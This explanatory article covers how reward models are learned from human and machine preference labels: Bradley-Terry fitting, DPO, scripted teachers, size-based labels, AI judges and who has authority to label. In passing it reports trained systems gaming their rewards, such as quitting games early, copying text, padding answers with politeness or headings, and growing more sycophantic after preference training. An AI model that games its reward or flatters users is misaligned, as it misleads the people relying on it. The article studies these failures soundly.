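# Learning rewards from machine-generated preferences, and the assumption of a hidden reward

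## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it comes to favor actions that lead to more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and the reward function is the rule that turns situations and actions into rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The room temperature is the situation, turning the heater on or off is the action, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

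An engineer can write some reward functions in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to write one. A rough formula over the robot's sensor readings often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

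Most people can look at two attempts at a task and pick the better one. So researchers collect many such choices, infer a reward function that would explain them, and train the agent on it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the choices and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model makes them.

Inferring a reward from comparisons requires assuming that whoever made the choices was following a hidden reward, a reward function that nobody has written down but that can be inferred from the choices. This is at least a natural way to describe a person who wants a clean table. It is less clear what the assumption means when a program made the choices, as many programs now do.

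### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their labellers watched pairs of segments, which were one- or two-second stretches of the agent's behaviour shown as video clips. The loop has five steps, and work on language models still follows the same general steps.

1. The current policy acts and leaves a record of its behaviour. A language model does this by writing two answers to the same prompt.
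2. Two segments, or two answers, go to a labeller, who picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label.
3. A supervised-learning program fits a reward function to all the labels so far. The result is the learned reward, or reward model.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more of the learned reward.
5. The new policy behaves differently from the old one, so the loop starts again with fresh pairs.

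A labeller could also declare a tie, which the fitting step counted as half a choice each way, or decline to compare the two clips, in which case the pair was discarded. To choose which pairs to show labellers, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

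Repeating the loop matters for some tasks. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, saw a similar effect in one of their summarization tasks. Labellers preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout training to the one trained with a single initial batch 71% of the time. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, a single initial batch worked just as well.

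### From choices to numbers

Step 3 needs a choice model, a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of choosing one option over another. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. For two options A and B with rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the labeller picks A. For a segment, $r(A)$ is the partial return, the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. For a language model it is a single score for a whole answer. Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

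If three answers have hidden rewards of 0, 1 and 2, neighbouring answers differ by one, so the better one is chosen with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The best and the worst differ by two, which gives 0.88. Under this model, a labeller who compares those two a hundred times will pick the worst about twelve times. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same choice probabilities, since only the differences enter the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore advise interpreting a learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

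Fitting runs the calculation in the other direction. The program looks for the reward function with the smallest cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

summed over all labelled pairs, where $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B and one half for a tie. If the current reward function puts A two points above B, a label for A costs 0.13 and a label for B costs 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive, and the program shifts the scores to avoid them. Suppose 73 of 100 labels on a pair favour A. The loss is then smallest when $P(A \succ B)$ is 0.73, which puts the gap at one. With 88 labels out of 100 the gap would be two. All the information about *how much* better A is comes from how often the labels go the other way. In practice a pair may have only one label, and a neural network has to pool the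 evidence across pairs that resemble each other.

The Bradley-Terry model is a claim about how labellers err, and Christiano and colleagues modified it. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison is. For a reward gap of two, this lowers the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 0.88 to 0.84, and the probability stays below 0.95 however large the gap.

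### From numbers to a policy

Once there is a learned reward, step 4 could simply push the policy towards the highest score. For language models this goes badly. The reward model has seen only outputs like the ones people compared, and a policy that wanders far from those can collect high scores for text nobody would want. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

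Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the policy $\pi$ being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues, who used this penalty when they brought the loop to language models, wanted to keep the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid and to preserve some variety in its answers. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked labellers to judge only style.

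This objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the three answers from before start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, they end up with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Halving $\beta$ raises the best answer's probability to 87%.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this solution to give the reward in terms of the policy. An answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a constant shared by all answers to that prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves the policy as the only unknown in the loss, so a developer can train the policy directly on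 the labels without building a reward model. The derivation still assumes a hidden reward and the Bradley-Terry model, so doubts about either apply to DPO as well.

### From robot clips to AI feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with independently introducing the modern form of learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. On Atari games, they used 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed.

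Researchers used machine-made labels from the beginning to test the method. Alongside human labellers, Christiano and colleagues used a program that compared the true rewards of both clips and picked the clip with the higher reward. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar with a classifier that scored how positive a text was. In both cases the researchers had set the hidden reward themselves, so they could check how much of it the method recovered.

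Their main experiments used human comparisons, about 5,000 for a style task and 60,000 for summarization. RLHF then became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022. In December of that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a language model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked which was better according to a written principle, drawn from a list of roughly ten. They used the model's answers as training labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. This time there was no known reward to check against. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. On summarization, human evaluators liked the two equally well.

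Lambert now describes AI feedback as a default method. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used four open datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in one, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in another. The two datasets with human choices supplied 7,000 and 22,000 pairs. Lambert reports that many in the industry still regard human data as a major advantage, and that the mix of human and AI data behind the leading companies' latest models is not public.

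### Four things that are easy to confuse

The loop involves four different things: what people value, the choices people make, the choices a machine makes in their place, and the learned reward. Each step treats two of them as the same.

People's choices sometimes cannot reveal what they value, although collecting labels from them assumes that they do. The standard robotics tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces in the robot's joints, but a person watching a video clip cannot see torque. Comparisons could not have conveyed that part of the goal, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. Labellers can also use a shortcut when they choose. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. One explanation the researchers offer is that some labellers checked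 for copying as a quick test of accuracy. People also disagree about which text is best. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarization tasks.

Using machine labels adds the assumption that the machine chooses as people would, or at least that any differences do no harm. Lee and colleagues measured the share of pairs on which the AI label matched the human one. They sensibly kept this separate from human evaluations of the finished policy, since a policy can turn out well even when its training labels often disagree with people's. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid some human choices, because their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful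 questions and so taught an earlier assistant to be evasive. They intended the machine labels to be closer to what people value than the human labels had been. The machine labels may well be closer, but measuring their agreement with human labels could not show this.

Fitting the reward assumes that the choices, whoever made them, came from a hidden reward by way of the choice model. Rafailov and colleagues write that preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model". The program in the 2017 experiments did choose according to a reward, but it never made the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With an AI judge applying a list of principles, even the existence of a single reward is an open question. Minimizing the loss doesn't show whether this assumption holds, because it yields *some* reward function for any set of labels.

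Training the policy assumes that a higher learned reward means more of what people value. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because this assumption is expected to hold only there, if at all. People can be asked whether they like the result, but Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to ask the same group who supplied the labels. Their approval shows that the policy fits their judgments, including any shortcuts they took, which training encouraged the policy to exploit.

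## How machines produce preference labels

There are three main ways to label a pair of outputs without a person. A program can compare their total rewards using a reward the researchers already know, go by how each output was made, or ask an AI model which output is better. All three methods produce a list of pairs with a winner marked, but they differ in what would make a label correct.

### Scripted teachers

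A scripted teacher is a program that labels pairs by computing a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human labellers. Researchers mostly use scripted teachers to test learning methods, because a fair comparison needs many training runs and people label too slowly to supply them all.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard benchmark around the idea. It has four simulated tasks, two in which a robot learns to walk and two in which a robot arm handles objects, and each task comes with a reward function that its designers wrote. The teacher receives two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, each a record of $H$ states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The basic teacher, called the oracle, compares their partial returns. It picks $\sigma^0$ if

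$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^0, a_t^0) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)$$

and $\sigma^1$ otherwise.

Real people are less reliable than this, so the benchmark also has five imperfect teachers. They share one formula for the probability of picking $\sigma^0$:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

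The parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty) sets how closely the teacher's choices follow the reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher chooses between the clips at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choices approach the oracle's. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the early part of a clip counts. When $\gamma$ is 1, every moment counts equally, and when it is below 1, the last moments count most, as they might for a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended.

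Three settings besides this formula affect the labels. If even the better segment's total falls below a skip threshold, the program discards the pair. If the two totals are within a tie threshold of each other, it records half a choice for each segment. After choosing a segment, it flips the label with probability $\epsilon$.

Suppose clip A shows a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step for five steps, then falls over and earns nothing for five more. In clip B the robot earns nothing for five steps and then 0.9 per step for the last five. The totals are 5 and 4.5. Each imperfect teacher changes one thing about the oracle:

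| Teacher | Setting | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ | A every time |
| Random | $\beta = 1$ | A 62% of the time |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B every time (weighted totals of 2.4 and 3.7) |
| Skipping | skip threshold of, say, 6 | None |
| Tie-giving | tie threshold of, say, 1 | Half a choice each |

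The random teacher errs mostly when the two clips are close in quality, while the mistaken teacher errs just as often when one clip is far better. The mistaken teacher is also wrong twice as often as Christiano and colleagues assumed humans would be, because they modelled human error as random answers, half of which would still be right. The short-sighted teacher consistently follows a different rule, with no random errors, and a reward model that adds up the rewards in a clip cannot reproduce that rule exactly.

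With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1, the random teacher is exactly the Bradley-Terry model applied to partial returns, the model that the learning algorithms assume. Yet Lee, Smith and colleagues found that both algorithms they tested often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, and fairly well with the oracle, which makes none of the errors the model predicts. A correct choice model evidently doesn't make up for wrong labels when labels are limited. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-giving teachers were more useful than the oracle.

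Since the benchmark's designers wrote the hidden reward, researchers can train one agent on it and another on the learned reward, then compare their scores. A good result shows that the method recovered the designers' formula. The benchmark relies on the assumption that this formula describes what a person would want from a walking robot, but doesn't test it.

### Labels from how the outputs were made

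To construct a preference, someone produces two outputs by different methods, one of which should give better results. A program then labels that method's output as preferred without examining either output, so this requires no reward function or judge.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that produces preference labels by deliberately making play worse. It starts from a few unranked recordings of a mediocre player.

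1. A program trains a policy to copy the recordings.
2. The copy plays again at several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. For any two attempts from different noise levels, a program labels the less noisy one as the winner.
4. A reward model learns from these labels, and a new policy trains on the learned reward.

Two simulated robots each made five attempts at each of 20 noise levels. Each robot's 100 attempts contain 4,750 pairs from different levels, so a single recording yields thousands of labels.

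The rule assumes that the copy plays better than chance and that more noise makes it play worse. Brown and colleagues proved that, if the copy is significantly better than random play, average performance very probably falls as noise rises, and they measured such a decline in practice. But each label compares two particular attempts, and averages are weak evidence of which one scored higher when the noise levels are only 0.05 apart. If the copy gets stuck against a wall, for instance, a random move can free it, so the noisier attempt scores higher and the label is wrong.

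Noisy attempts may also tend to end early, in which case a reward model could fit the labels by rewarding survival. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained other agents on a reward of 1 per time step. D-REX outperformed these agents on every Atari game except Pong. Pong was also the only one of nine tasks where D-REX failed to beat the best recording. D-REX averaged −9.5 on Pong, while the recorded player averaged 3.7.

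With a language model, a developer can produce a deliberately bad answer more directly, by asking for one. In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a program makes two copies of each prompt and inserts a phrase just before the assistant's answer, such as "(thoughtful response)" in the first copy and "(thoughtless response)" in the second. The model answers both, and the program labels the answer to the first copy as the winner. For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 such pairs of phrases and drew one at random each time.

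This assumes that the phrase moves the answer in the intended direction and changes little else. Yang and colleagues therefore worded the two versions as similarly as possible. They also removed many mentions of politeness from the phrases, because the trained policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

Some labels are still wrong. In one of the randomly selected pairs that Yang and colleagues printed, a user insists that fat people smell because they sweat. The answer generated with the positive phrase raises the question of whether the user has ever met a fat person. The answer generated with the negative phrase mentions the stigma that fat people face and how hard they work to improve their lives. The second answer is arguably kinder, but the label marks it as worse.

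A judge might have caught that. Yang and colleagues tested whether judging helps overall by having a language model relabel the same pairs. When the model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size), GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels to the one trained on the new labels 86% of the time, for both harmlessness and helpfulness. The model could write a good and a bad answer on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart afterwards. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were close on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the relabelled version won 64% of the time on story outlines.

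The simplest rule is that a larger model's answer beats a smaller one's. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) combined it with two others that favor prompts with more examples and prompts with better examples. The researchers ranked five setups this way, from a 30-billion-parameter model down to a 7-billion-parameter model with a single example. The rules can conflict, and they had to settle this by hand. They ranked a model with three carefully written examples first and the same model with five ordinary examples second.

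Kim and colleagues admit that their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual answers, and they filtered the pairs heavily. One filter discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know", as well as winning answers that were suspiciously short. Another used a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept a pair only if that model agreed with the label. Stack Exchange users vote on answers, so this filter reintroduced some human judgment. Five answers to each of 10,000 prompts give up to 100,000 pairs, and the final dataset had 13,000.

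Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used the size rule with no judge or filter. They accept that a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. For example, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one Llama model solves 84% of the problems and a smaller one solves 76%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the smaller model would be right and the larger one wrong on about 12% of problems, and the size rule would favour the wrong answer on each of these. Both models would be right on another 63%. The mistakes probably overlap, which would make the true share of wrong labels lower than 12%.

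The rule of preferring the larger model's answer is even less reliable between model families, and Geng and colleagues paired only models from the same family. In one experiment in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the winning answers come from OLMo 2 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, and the losing answers come from the older Tülu 2, which has 7 billion. Labeling these answers by model size would reverse the preferences.

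Geng and colleagues argue that such labels can work even if both answers are poor, because training picks up the direction of the difference. They tested this with a trivial goal, increasing the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their model initially wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. They then trained it with DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, so the labels indicated that more headings were better but not how many were enough. The trained model wrote 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into one.

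If all the pairs come from the same two sources, it is possible to work out exactly what reward the labels imply. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that the favoured source, such as the larger model, writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, and let $p_-(y)$ be the same probability for the other source. Given a pair of answers A and B, the probability that A is the one from the favoured source, and so the winner, is

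$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(A)\,p_-(B) + p_+(B)\,p_-(A)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $p_-(A)\,p_-(B)$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

The labels therefore fit the usual choice model perfectly, with a hidden reward that measures how typical an answer is of one source rather than the other. An answer that the larger model is three times as likely to write as the smaller one gets a reward of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, whether the difference comes from correct arithmetic or longer sentences.

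### AI judges

An AI judge, unlike a construction rule, considers the content of the outputs. To compare a pair of answers in Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues start with a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. The assistant in training writes two answers. A program then combines the conversation, a principle and the two answers into a multiple-choice question, with the answers as options (A) and (B). The question ends with the words "The answer is:" and comes after worked examples of the same kind.

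A second language model, the feedback model, then assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. The program takes the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescales them so that they add up to one. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This result is a soft label. The loss function uses it as the value of $\mu$, which would be 1 or 0 for a person's choice. Training on a soft label of 0.75 moves the reward gap towards 1.1. One soft label therefore gives information about *how much* better an answer is, which would otherwise require many choices.

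Soft labels, which keep the model's probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, add useful information only if those probabilities are well calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that the calibration was reasonably good, meaning that options with a probability of 75% were right about 75% of the time. Soft labels led to much better results than rounded ones.

For each pair, the program draws the principle at random from a list of 16, many of them similar. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, described as what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Others are to avoid preachy or condescending answers. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from the whole list gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout.

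The random draw also blends the principles. Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 12 of the 16 principles clearly favour A and the other four clearly favour B. Over many such pairs, the labels will favour A 75% of the time, and the reward model will learn the same gap as if all 16 principles had mildly favoured A. A developer who wants to keep the disagreement visible can use a separate judge for each principle and fit a separate reward model to each judge's labels. The developer then has to choose how much weight each principle gets, which the random draw otherwise sets by default.

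Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before answering. They used a model that they had already trained to be helpful, since it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually ended with a clear choice, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%, which helped more than a looser limit of 20% to 80%. A label of 99% would have pulled the reward gap towards 4.6, but at 60% the target is only 0.4. Under the tighter limit, nearly every label shows which answer won but almost nothing about the margin, which the researchers have set themselves.

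A single reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by machine and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by humans.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues, whose comparison of AI and human feedback came up earlier, used a slightly different procedure, described below for summaries of Reddit posts.

1. The prompt opens with a preamble. The short version asks which summary is better. The detailed version works as a rubric, defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality much as instructions for human raters would.
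2. The post and the two summaries follow, with a request to explain which summary is better. The judge writes its reasoning.
3. The program adds this reasoning to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word.
4. The program repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the two results.

The last step averages the scores from both orders because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a particular position. If a judge gives a summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. If a judge always gives 0.9 to the first summary and 0.1 to the second, the label is 0.5, a tie. Averaging stops the position bias from deciding the winner, but it can't show which summary is better if the judge responded only to position.

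For harmlessness, the prompt asks which answer is *more* harmful, so training discourages the answer the judge picks. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that a machine label for a pair of summaries cost 6 cents at GPT-4's prices at the time, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

The judge can also score answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. It is asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, rescales the result to between −1 and 1, and uses it directly as the reward during training. This requires no reward model or choice model. When both methods used the same small judge for summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time over the one trained through a reward model. One suggested reason is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the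 policy moves away from the answers the model learned from, while the judge can score whatever the policy writes.

The pairwise method can also be used for robots. A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so a program can give it two camera images and a description of the goal, such as a folded cloth, and ask which image is closer to the goal. This is attractive for tasks where nobody can write a reward formula. But a still image doesn't show speed or force, much as the video clips given to human labellers in 2017 didn't show torque.

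Researchers have much less to check an AI judge's label against. They have no reward formula to compute and no record of which answer was supposed to be better. The closest thing to a ground truth is the written principle or preamble, and its meaning in a particular case depends on the judge applying it.

### What developers use now

The leading companies keep their data mix private, so most detailed accounts come from open models. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, used an AI judge. According to Geng and colleagues, several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the winner and a lower-scoring one the loser. The scoring cost about $10,000.

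Geng and colleagues assigned preference labels by model size. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every winning answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every losing one. A model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although neither of the models that wrote the answers was stronger than the one being trained.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a more recent open model, adopts the idea. Further training the model to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, made it worse. The model improved when that reasoning was instead the winning half of each preference pair, and much worse output from a 0.6-billion-parameter model was the losing half.

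Other developers now reuse these labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training that model on the Olmo 3 pairs, which at first lowered its benchmark accuracy. The developers traced the problem to the model's architecture, which splits the work among specialized sub-networks, and fixed it by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load between them. The size rule isn't guaranteed to work, however. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports disappointing results for pairs made with the 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

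Olmo 3 also uses a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists its preference data as 125,000 pairs from the size rule, 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. The study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user who is wrong, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the size-rule pairs alone. One possible reason is that the size rule rewards whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, which may include agreeing with the user.

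## What it means for a machine's preference to stand in for a person's

A developer who replaces human labels with machine labels may be assuming that the machine gives the same labels people would, that its labels imply the same reward, that they lead to an equally good policy, or that the machine has the same right to decide as the people it replaces. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but one can be true when another is false.

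### One pair, four standards

Take the question "Was the moon landing faked?" Answer A explains the evidence that the landing was real, and answer B declines to discuss it. Suppose 73 of 100 people pick A, and an AI judge gives A a probability of 95%.

The judge favours the same answer as most people, so its label matches theirs, but the implied rewards differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is one point higher than B's if A is preferred 73% of the time, and 2.9 points higher if A is preferred 95% of the time.

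A policy trained on the judge's labels may still turn out well. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ in the KL penalty is 1, training on the human labels gives a policy that writes A 73% of the time, and training on the judge's labels raises this to 95%. A has the higher reward under people's preferences, so the second policy does better on this question. The inflated gap matters when a good explanation comes with something people dislike, such as rudeness. People would prefer the refusal once rudeness took more than one point off the explanation's reward, but under the judge's reward it would have to take off more than 2.9.

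None of this gives the judge a right to decide how an assistant should handle conspiracy theories. Suppose the developer had promised to follow the majority of eleven people drawn at random from the same population. About one such panel in twenty would choose B, and the developer would still have a reason to follow that choice, because of who the panel members were and what the developer had promised them. The judge has no such claim, even though its choice matched the population's.

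In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on preference labels "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a good policy. The size rule, for instance, produced a competitive model despite many wrong labels.

### Three roles for a labeller

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might give weight to a labeller's judgment: extension, evidence and authority. The paper is mainly about human labellers, but each reason also implies a test for machine labellers.

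Under extension, labellers apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The InstructGPT paper, which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, says the model was aligned "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This role doesn't require a person, and a machine's label is valid in it if the designers would have chosen the same answer. They can check a machine judge against a sample of their own labels and overrule it when they disagree.

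Labels that serve as evidence give the designers a reason to believe something they didn't already know, which may be a fact such as the correct dosage of a medication. For factual questions, a machine label is valid if the judge is reliable on that kind of question, which developers can test using questions with known answers. They should be careful about counting votes, because a machine judge may repeat the same mistake. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. Asking a machine judge eleven times doesn't improve accuracy if it makes the same mistake every time.

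The evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. The valid label is then a proportion, which for the moon-landing pair would be 73% for A. A judge that gave A 95% would be wrong about the community, even though most people chose A. Coyne advises against measuring quality by agreement between labellers in such cases, because labellers should disagree when the population is divided.

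A labeller with authority gives the developer a reason to act, whether or not the label is correct. Coyne compares such labellers to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to giving it a say. Neither condition depends on accuracy, so a machine judge could pass every test of its labels and still have no authority.

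The roles call for different procedures, and a procedure suited to one can undermine another. For example, a developer who wants labellers to represent the public shouldn't remove the ones who disagree with the company. Coyne also warns that companies may avoid responsibility for a decision by attributing it to experts or the public while keeping control of it themselves.

Coyne advises choosing a role for each quality separately. Designers can settle an assistant's tone by extension, since the assistant is their product. He treats whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election as a matter for authority. There is a fact about who won, but whether to state it or refuse is a political choice, and the public should have a say in it. The same is true of the moon-landing pair, though the stakes are lower.

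### Who writes the constitution

Constitutional AI divides the work between people and a model, and Coyne reads it as a mixture of roles. The designers choose principles specific enough to carry some of their own preferences, which is extension. The model, acting as judge, then works out what a principle means for a particular pair of responses by drawing on its training text, which reflects how people use words like "harmful". Coyne treats this as evidence or, in some sense, authority, depending on what the judge draws on. Evidence seems the better description, because reflecting a community's standards doesn't make a model that community's representative.

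Human labellers can't both imitate the designers and judge independently, so mixing these roles is usually incoherent for them. The mixture makes more sense when the roles belong to separate steps. Designers may want "harmful" to mean whatever people generally mean by it, and a judge that tracks other people's preferences then also serves the designers' preferences.

A machine judge may not give its developer fully independent evidence, because its preferences may partly reflect the developer's own past choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a model that ranks answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI instructed the model only to apply the document, but says that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text.

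*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues in favour of Constitutional AI that a written list of principles is easier to debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But readers can't tell from the list how the model behaves. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier work had not investigated how far a trained model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

If the principles matter this much, the public could write them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with a sample of 1,002 US adults representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

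A program sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated levels of support in the two groups:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 to get as many distinct ideas as there are in the constitution of Anthropic, the company that developed Constitutional AI. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

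The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. In the moon-landing pair, which comes from these models, the public model explained the evidence and the other refused to answer.

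The public model's answers to opinion polls, however, were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. A judge that copied people's opinions would have gone against their principles, because they wanted the assistant to stay neutral.

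On Coyne's reading, the judge in this version extends the judgment of a representative body instead of the company's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring is somewhat stricter than majority rule, since a statement needs at least 72% support in both groups to reach the cutoff, but a minority spread across the two groups can still lose every time.

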